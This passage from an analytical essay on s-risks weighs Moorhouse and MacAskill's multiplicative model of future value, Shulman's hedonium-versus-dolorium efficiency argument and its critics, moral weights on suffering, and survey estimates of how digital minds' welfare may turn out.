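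These examples support the claim that serious flaws are common on many moral views, but they can't simply be added together, because the views contradict each other. A law that prevents a catastrophe according to one view may cause one according to another. Moorhouse and MacAskill also stress that none of these views has to imply that the world is worse than extinction, or even that it is getting worse. Their example of animal farming is different because the flaw is suffering itself.

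### Multiplying the factors

They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. A future that scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of ten factors would then have a value of only 0.8^10, or about 0.11. It would need to score about 0.93 on every factor to be mostly great, and about 0.99 to be a eutopia.

One very low score lowers the product even more. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to about 0.02. They compare this to a life that is going well in every respect except for severe depression.

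A similar calculation seems to show that suffering is likely. If a civilisation faces ten possible sources of serious harm, each with a 5% chance of occurring, its chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. So there is about a 40% chance that at least one occurs.

Both calculations depend on how the factors are related. With known scores of 0.8, the result of 0.11 depends only on the assumption that a high score on one factor can't make up for a low score on another. If the scores are uncertain, it also matters whether they rise and fall together. Moorhouse and MacAskill's simple model draws each score independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The table compares this with the opposite extreme, in which the factors all have the same score and the harms either all happen or none do.

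| | Independent | Moving together |
|---|---|---|
| Average value with five factors | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Average value with ten factors | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Chance of at least one of ten harms | 40% | 5% |

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a wise and careful civilisation would tend to do well on many factors at once, and a cruel or careless one badly. The chance of at least one harm could also be slightly above 40%. If at most one of the ten harms can happen, the chance is 50%. The expected number of harms is 0.5 in every case. If the harms occur together, harm is less frequent but more severe, because all ten would strike the same civilisation.

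The multiplicative model can also give misleading results with a very large number of factors. The reviewer in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that if there are hundreds, the average future might have only about 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one. In the simple model with independent factors, the average product does fall that low with 66 factors. But a best feasible future also does much worse when it has to get 66 things right. If we define it as the 99.99th percentile, the average future is worth around 0.3% of it, which is dismal but a long way from 10^-20. (A handful of very good futures raise that average, and the typical future is worth far less.)

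#### Avoiding all suffering also takes many successes

The calculation with ten harms shows why the absence of suffering isn't necessarily easy to reach. A world without severe suffering has to avoid or remove every source of it. That is also a long list of conditions, and failing to meet even one would leave some severe suffering.

However, a future without art, humour or scientific curiosity wouldn't necessarily have more sources of suffering, and a new source could arise even if all three survived. S-risks depend on how many ways severe suffering could arise, how likely each is and whether anyone would stop it.

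The risk of lasting harm depends heavily on how likely people are to stop a harm once it starts. If each of the ten harms still has a 5% chance of starting, but people notice and end 80% of those that do, each has a 1% chance of lasting. The chance that at least one lasts then falls from 40% to about 10%. If people end only 20% of them, perhaps because the victims are powerless, it is about 34%. Suffering can limit itself in this way because people in pain usually want it to stop. Missing goods have no obvious equivalent, since people who have never known some great good may not miss it.

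On moral views that count goods and bads separately and limit how much the goods can be worth, it would be easy to create enough flourishing for a mostly great future, but extremely hard to keep suffering low enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star reaches half that limit. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars could then reach nearly all of it. But if it used one part in 10^22 of its resources for bad things, it would create a star system of them. If bads count as heavily as goods, that one system would be enough to stop the future from being mostly great.

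### From a disappointing future to a hellish one

Before the difficulty of flourishing can tell us much about s-risks, we need to know how often failure involves mass suffering. If there is a 60% chance that the future fails to flourish, and 5% of such failures contain astronomical suffering, these failures contribute 3 percentage points to the risk. Raising the chance of failure to 90% adds only another 1.5 points. But if half of all failures contain astronomical suffering, the contribution is 30 points to begin with and rises to 45. The percentage of failures that are hellish therefore matters much more than whether flourishing is difficult or very difficult. (Mostly great futures could add to the risk too.)

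So the objection needs an extra premise to connect failure with suffering. That premise might be that suffering is simple enough to arise by accident, or that it is useful to agents who don't care about it, for instance as a way to control workers or threaten enemies.

There is a reasonable argument for the version about accidents. Yudkowsky says valuable things appear because somebody who values them works to create them. That seems right for something as complicated as a good society, but it isn't true of everything. A comment in *On the fragility of values* notes that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. Suffering could be a by-product in the same way. If flourishing has to be designed and suffering doesn't, a civilisation that pursues neither might produce only suffering.

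A comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives rough odds that other minds would share some of our features:

| Feature | Evolved alien species | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | high | medium |
| A human kind of boredom, which seeks steady novelty | medium | low |
| A sense of humour | low | low |

The reasoning is that learning from rewards and penalties is a simple solution for evolution to find, while human boredom and humour depend on more particular facts about us. Another reader complained that the comment gave too little argument for these odds, which are only one person's guesses. But they suggest that a mind could easily lose much of what makes human life rich and still be able to suffer.

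Such a mind could probably still feel pleasure, because the odds are for pleasure and pain together. So the fact that pain is simple doesn't imply that there would be more pain than pleasure. To conclude that, we would need evidence about how the minds lived.

#### Simple pain and simple pleasure

Someone might instead argue that pain and pleasure are equally simple but not equally important. In *Asymmetries in Value* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Hurka describes one world that contains only intense mindless pleasure and another that contains only intense physical pain. It seems natural to say that the first world is somewhat good but not very good, while the second is extremely bad. If so, a world needs many kinds of good to be very good, but pain alone can make it very bad.

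Hurka's wording slightly favours this answer, since he calls the pleasure mindless but not the pain. A classical utilitarian would still reject it, because on their view enough intense pleasure makes a world very good. But people who would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users any experiences they like, should take the point seriously. They think pleasant feelings are a poor replacement for a real life, but few of them think agony produced by a machine would be harmless just because it had no real cause.

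Paul Christiano has argued that how good a world is depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it good, and that future agents will make more of this effort than we do. This case for optimism may be weaker if what we value is complex. Agents would then have to get many things right, so their effort may achieve less, and a small amount of deliberate kindness may not outweigh a large amount of harm done through carelessness.

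Suppose the future that scores 0.8 on each of ten factors also contains suffering that lowers its value by 0.2 on the same scale. If the value of its good things is the average of the factors, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it is the product, the total is 0.11 − 0.2, or about −0.09. The future goes from good to bad, although the amount of suffering is the same. Complexity can therefore weaken a forecast that the good will outweigh the bad without making a large total of suffering any more likely. Even then, the forecast is weaker only if simple pleasures can't cancel simple pains.

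#### Suffering that people keep for other reasons

Complex values might increase suffering more directly. People who care only about happiness have no reason to preserve misery unless it leads to more happiness elsewhere, but those who also care about freedom, authenticity, justice or wild nature may accept some misery. They might let people harm themselves, refuse to interfere with predators, or protect a traditional way of life that is hard on its children.

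One of Yudkowsky's readers raised a related worry, that human morality varies so much that a future which preserved it could still horrify many of us. But having many values also gives people extra reasons to prevent extreme suffering, which usually damages several of those values at once. As Sotala and Gloor point out, a mind in agony probably isn't flourishing, has unsatisfied desires and may have lost its autonomy. However, complex values also give people more excuses for tolerating milder suffering. The danger is greatest when the excuse concerns something they love and the victims are beings they hardly notice, as with wild animals.

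### Rare harms and missed opportunities

A narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for those arrangements. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this comparison to warn that a great future is not necessarily very unlikely just because few possible futures are great. They define how narrow the target is by asking what would happen if people made no more effort than today to promote the best outcomes. If future people care deeply about getting things right, many of them may succeed.

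MacAskill is nonetheless fairly pessimistic about reaching the best futures. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what it could. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the value of a best feasible future (20% × 10%), while guaranteeing that survivors reach such a future would add 72% (80% × 90%).

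This pessimism is compatible with his view that people will create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, because most resources might go to waste. But the bad things could still involve a great deal of suffering. Imagine that a civilisation uses 1% of its resources to create excellent lives and 0.1% to create terrible ones, and that the other 98.9% produce nothing of value. Missed opportunities would then be almost a thousand times as common as bad things. If bad things deserve ten times the weight of good ones, the top of MacAskill's range, the terrible lives would cancel out all the excellent ones. If the civilisation spanned 20 billion galaxies, the terrible lives would use the resources of 20 million of them.

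He also gives work on s-risks lower priority partly because they are hard to reduce. He notes that many people who focus on s-risks have come to think they are clueless about what would help. This is a reason to doubt that we can prevent s-risks, but it isn't evidence about how likely they are.

Replies to the essays have focused on this neglected negative side. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to let each factor range only from 0 to 1, because humanity could easily produce a future worse than nothing. The product of such factors can't fall below zero, so the model rules out a future with net suffering whatever values the factors take. Just allowing negative scores would not fix this, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one (−0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25), so a second disaster would make the future count as good. A better model would count the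 bad things separately and subtract them.

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader argued that future people may alter themselves and their descendants so much that we should expect the future to be neutral. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or not worth attention. Their introduction to the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, mentions that society could even end up dystopian.

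We can infer almost nothing about the probability of an s-risk from the expectation that the future will be neutral or mediocre on average. The forecasts below all have an average value of 0.1, the upper end of what MacAskill expects from a surviving civilisation. A hellish future counts as −1, as far below extinction as a best feasible future is above it.

| Forecast | Average value | Chance of a hellish future |
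|---|---|---|
| Every future is pleasant but worth only 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 10% best feasible, 90% empty | 0.1 | 0% |
| 55% best feasible, 45% hellish | 0.1 | 45% |

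## Does a unit of resources buy as much happiness as suffering?

A civilisation could devote a hundred times as many resources to happiness as to suffering and still contain more suffering, if each unit of resources produced over a hundred times as much suffering as happiness. To forecast the balance, we need to know how much of each a unit of resources can produce, as well as how people will use those resources.

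### Hedonium and dolorium

Life on Earth turns very little of the available energy into feelings. The Sun gives off about three trillion times as much energy as plants and algae capture, and animals' nervous systems run on a small part of what they capture. Shulman (*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, 2012) considers a civilisation that uses energy on this scale to run minds on very efficient computers, and strips those minds down to whatever produces the most pleasure or pain.

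He uses *hedonium* to mean computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and *dolorium* to mean hardware optimised to produce the most pain. A joule of energy yields H units of pleasure in hedonium or D units of pain in dolorium. If a civilisation devoted a substantial part of its resources to either, Shulman thinks the feelings of humans and other animals would hardly affect the total. A classical utilitarian could then estimate the value of a settled galaxy as the amount of hedonium times H, minus the amount of dolorium times D.

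Shulman's default guess is that H = D. Pain may need access to conscious reflection or connections with memory and decisions, but pleasure seems to need the same things. If he is right, the balance will be positive as long as agents make moderately more hedonium than dolorium. He thinks this could result from quite weak benevolence, or from some pleasure-seekers turning themselves into hedonium for selfish reasons.

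The worst pains we know seem stronger than the best pleasures, so this may seem too optimistic. Shulman attributes the difference to evolution, since an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains by mating once. Someone designing hedonium can ignore reproduction and set the pleasure to its maximum. Shulman suspects that people who had felt pleasures that strong would give suffering less extra weight.

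This is a good reason not to infer from how badly we can be hurt that D is greater than H. But discounting that evidence for an asymmetry doesn't give us evidence that the two are equal. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that Shulman doesn't justify his appeal to symmetry, and adds that most of us are as far from having felt the worst possible suffering as from having felt the greatest possible pleasure. H = D is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about either quantity, but that person should also take seriously the possibility that one is ten times the other.

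The reason strong pain evolved might also apply to some designed minds. If future minds have to compete, and intense suffering motivates them best, the Center expects such suffering to persist. This wouldn't change how much pleasure hedonium could produce, but the minds doing the work might experience more suffering than pleasure.

### What counts as a unit

Knutsson (2017) doubts that H = D has a clear meaning. He imagines someone asking whether a joule could produce more "fearons" (units of fear) or "pridons" (units of pride). We can't answer without knowing what counts as one of each. Some philosophers define the unit as the smallest difference in feeling that a person can notice. But a machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible could produce a great many without suffering especially badly, which might strike us as cheating.

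Knutsson also points out that H and D measure efficiency rather than intensity. Hardware optimised for pleasure might produce a trillion mild pleasures instead of a single overwhelming one. So even if H = D, the worst possible pain could be much more intense than the best possible pleasure. This matters to someone who thinks extreme suffering is especially bad, though not to a classical utilitarian, who cares only about the sum.

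Shulman suggests comparing pain and pleasure by looking at agents' choices and at how many neurons, or their equivalents, each feeling involves. Choices show how much pleasure someone would accept as compensation for a given pain. But if someone demands a lot, we can't tell whether the pain is more intense than the pleasure or they just care more about avoiding it. We also have to decide whose choice counts. The Center for Reducing Suffering asks what it means to call a mixture of pleasure and pain satisfying on balance when the beings in pain say that nothing could compensate for it.

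### Is pain easier to produce?

Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware. Knutsson suggests that hardware that produces pain might be cheaper or easier to create than hardware that produces pleasure, even if it produces no more feeling per joule.

This matters less the longer the hardware runs. Suppose both kinds use 1 unit of energy a year, but hardware for pleasure takes 10 units to build and hardware for pain takes only 1. Over a single year, the pleasure takes 11 units and the pain takes 2, so the pleasure needs 5.5 times as much energy. Over a thousand years, the totals are 1,010 and 1,001, a difference of less than 1%. The energy used for building should therefore have little effect on the balance in a civilisation that lasts for millions of years. Ease of design could matter more, since a small or careless group might manage to make dolorium but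 not hedonium.

In a comment on Shulman's post, Gwern Branwen argued that good states are rarer than bad ones. Far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so he saw no reason to expect as many pleasant mental states as painful ones. He added that pleasure seems hard to induce, whereas stimulating a few nerves can cause horrific pain. Shulman replied that he had already set such evolutionary facts aside. Gwern answered that his argument was about entropy, or disorder. He reasoned that if pleasure requires a more orderly state than pain, it will take more resources to create and maintain in any kind of mind.

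Shulman answered that the order belongs to the healthy body, not to the pleasure. Evolution attached pain to damage, but a designer needn't do the same. He also had an explanation for why pain is so easy to trigger. Heat or strong pressure at one point on the body reliably indicates harm, so evolution could connect the nerves there to pain fairly directly. Good things are harder to identify, so pleasure has less direct connections.

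Shulman's argument seems stronger to me. A rare state is hard to find by chance, but it needn't take more resources to run. Very few patterns of pixels show a face, and nearly all the others look like static, yet a screen can use about as much power to show a face as to show static. However, another comment pointed out that this argument works best for minds cut off from the outside world. If a mind's happiness depends on true information about its surroundings, it can be happy only if its surroundings are good, and good surroundings take resources too.

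### How densely a utopia or dystopia can be packed

A similar problem arises if Hurka is right that pain alone can make a world very bad, but mindless pleasure alone can't make one very good. An excellent future would then need minds capable of friendship, meaning and love, and a world to pursue them in. If H stands for the most *value* a joule can produce, rather than the most pleasure, D could be a good deal larger than H.

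But something can be complicated to describe without needing much energy to run. A phone can play a film file containing billions of digits. A program a few lines long can calculate digits of pi for as long as it has power and memory. So to estimate how much energy a good life needs, we have to know what things make it good, not just how many there are.

Freedom and real relationships might take especially many resources to provide. Suppose a civilisation gives each citizen a private simulation of a varied and happy life, but all the lives follow roughly the same plan and the other characters exist only to react to the citizen. Many people would feel that something important was missing, because they would want friends with minds and memories of their own and a world where people could make real choices. A torturer could leave all of this out, because agony needs no real cause, and isolation,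 monotony and a lack of freedom would only make a dystopia worse. A dystopia could therefore run more minds on the same resources.

If a tormented mind needs 1 unit of energy, while a flourishing mind needs 1 unit for itself and 9 for its surroundings, D would be ten times H (assuming one life is as bad as the other is good). The real difference might be much smaller, because people can share their surroundings. In a town of a thousand people, the residents keep each other company, so nobody has to create extra minds as companions. A simulated town also needs detail only where somebody is looking.

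The worst suffering may also require a complex mind. People often suffer more when they dread tomorrow, remember a better life or feel that a friend has betrayed them, which requires foresight, memory or attachments. If pain without these is fairly mild, dolorium would need complex minds too, and D would be closer to H. But if agony without them is already about as bad as suffering can get, this reply doesn't help the optimist much, because a torturer could still choose the kind of suffering that takes fewer resources.

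A classical utilitarian can set aside the argument about density, since on their view blissful hardware ("hedonium") is valuable even without friends or freedom. But someone who sees no value in hedonium can't count the resources used to make it as a benefit.

### A break-even calculation

To see how these disagreements affect the balance, let *h* be the share of all resources that agents devote to happiness as efficiently as possible, and *d* the share they devote to suffering in the same way. Let *w* be the moral weight of a unit of suffering compared with a unit of happiness. The balance is h × H − w × d × D, which is positive when:

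**h/d > w × D/H**

Suppose agents put 1% of their resources into hedonium and 0.01% into dolorium, so that h/d = 100. The first four rows of the table keep these shares fixed and vary the efficiency and moral weight of suffering. The last two rows change only the amount of hedonium. One unit is the happiness from putting 1% of resources into hedonium.

| h | d | D/H | w | Balance | Total suffering (d × D) |
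|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 | 1 | +0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 | 10 | +0.90 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 10 | 4 | +0.60 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 10 | 10 | +9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 | 10 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

If pain and pleasure can be produced equally efficiently and matter equally, there is a hundred times as much happiness as is needed to offset the suffering. If dolorium is ten times as efficient and suffering matters ten times as much, that advantage disappears.

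In the last three rows, the balance ranges from clearly negative to strongly positive, but the amount of suffering stays the same. Extra hedonium can outweigh the dolorium, but it doesn't help the beings who suffer there. The amount of suffering could also be enormous. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 0.01% of the resources is the output of ten million stars, and a star like the Sun gives off more energy in a day than life on Earth has captured in its whole history. A civilisation could therefore easily pass the threshold for an s-risk while the balance stayed overwhelmingly positive.

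If h and d are averages over many possible futures, judging by the typical future can mislead. Suppose that in nine futures out of ten, 1% of resources goes to hedonium and 0.001% to dolorium, a ratio of a thousand to one, while in the tenth, 0.1% goes to hedonium and 1% to dolorium. The averages are then 0.91% and about 0.1%, a ratio of only about nine to one. With H = D and a weight of 10, the expected balance is slightly negative, even though the balance is strongly positive in nine of the ten futures.

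The calculation also leaves out minds that feel something while doing other work. Shulman thinks these would be orders of magnitude less important per unit of resources, but they could use most of the resources. In the first example, agents spend 98.99% of what they have on other things. If that produced suffering on balance, at a thousandth of the efficiency of dolorium, it would be equivalent to almost another 0.1% of dolorium. The ratio of happiness to suffering would fall from 100 to about 9. (If the workers were mildly happy instead, they would improve the balance by a similar amount.)

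h and d may not be independent. One of Shulman's readers argued that agents who want to make hedonium are the ones others could extort by threatening to make dolorium. If doubling h from 1% to 2% also doubled d from 0.01% to 0.02%, the ratio would still be 100 and the balance would double, but so would the suffering. Where nobody cares about pleasure or pain, both shares might be close to zero. The same reader expected competition to keep both small, because agents who spend resources on reproducing would outcompete those who spend them on bliss. In another comment, a reader asked whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

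### How much extra weight to give suffering

MacAskill reached his tentative weight of 4 to 10 in draft work that accounts for moral uncertainty. With h/d = 100 and H = D, the balance would still be very positive throughout that range. It would reach zero only if dolorium were 25 times as efficient as hedonium at a weight of 4, or 10 times as efficient at a weight of 10.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on directly contrary ones, which leaves much less room for error. If all this spending went into hedonium or dolorium, the balance would reach zero at an efficiency ratio of 10 for a weight of 4, and at a ratio of 4 for a weight of 10. So MacAskill's weights don't make the balance negative by themselves, but they could if combined with a moderate difference in efficiency.

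Moral uncertainty can raise the weight on suffering even if you think happiness and suffering probably matter equally. If you are 90% confident that w = 1 and 10% confident that w = 100, the average is 10.9. But this average assumes that happiness has the same value on both views. If you instead keep the value of suffering fixed, happiness is worth 1 on the first view and 0.01 on the second. Its average value is then 0.901, which implies a weight of only about 1.1. The weight you get from averaging moral views therefore depends heavily on how you compare them.

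David Althaus uses a version of the same break-even test in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. He compares the ratio of goods to bads that someone expects in the future with the extra weight they give to bads. They have more reason to focus on preventing extinction the further the ratio exceeds the weight, and reducing s-risks becomes more appealing the further the ratio falls below it. In his example of an exact balance, both numbers are 10.

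Althaus suggests finding out how people weigh happiness against suffering by asking how many happy people a new world would need before they would want to create it. The world would also contain 100 people in extreme suffering, and the happy people would live in a kind and intelligent civilisation without involuntary suffering. Someone who answers 100,000 wants a thousand happy people for each one who suffers. If each happy person also needs five times as many resources as each suffering person, agents would have to use 5,000 times as many resources for happiness as for suffering for the respondent to approve.

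This avoids Knutsson's problem with units, because the answer already combines how bad the suffering is with how much the person cares about it. Multiplying it by a separate D/H for intensity would count intensity twice. But the answers may vary with the example. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one good hour. He also warns that people may make up their numbers and their views may change within weeks.

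Experiments suggest that many people give suffering extra weight. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine studies with 5,776 participants. Participants tended to think that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall, but they also sometimes favoured adding unhappy people if this raised the average. A comment in *The psychology of population ethics* describes such views as implausible and raises the question of what philosophers should learn from them. The studies are good evidence of what people think, but they don't settle which weight is right.

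### Published probabilities

Few people have published probabilities for s-risks, and the available numbers are mostly guesses. A respondent in *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s risks* knew of no public estimates for comparing work on s-risks with other priorities. In a 2017 talk, the Foundational Research Institute argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, so its estimate depends on the probability of that extinction, which is also disputed.

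*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* puts the chance of an s-risk between now and shortly after superintelligence arrives at 0.1% to 10%. This is a personal judgement and doesn't cover what might happen later. The author worries that even if AI systems are generally good at cooperating, a single uncooperative one with 1% of the others' power might be enough to ruin their cooperation.

Surveys of experts have reached more people but asked about different things. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how good or bad human-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. Respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

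That 5% is not an estimate of the probability of an s-risk. The survey gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and extinction could leave nobody to suffer. The question was also about what happens to humans, so a future that was wonderful for people and dreadful for billions of digital minds might count as extremely good.

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Participants were asked to assume that somebody creates the first digital mind by 2040 using machine learning, and to say whether the total welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative ten years later. Of the 52 who answered, 20% expected it to be negative. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), where 4 was roughly neutral,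 the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4.

The optimists suggested that designers might build digital minds to be happy, that happy minds might be more productive or easier to sell, and that some minds could modify themselves to avoid bad experiences. The pessimists worried about painful training, monotonous work and owners who would treat the minds as tools.

The 20% is the share of respondents who expected a negative total, not the probability of one. Someone who expected a positive total might still think a negative one had a 40% chance. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds especially likely or important. Most respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years, so their answers mostly concern the first ordinary digital minds, not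 a civilisation able to make hedonium or dolorium.
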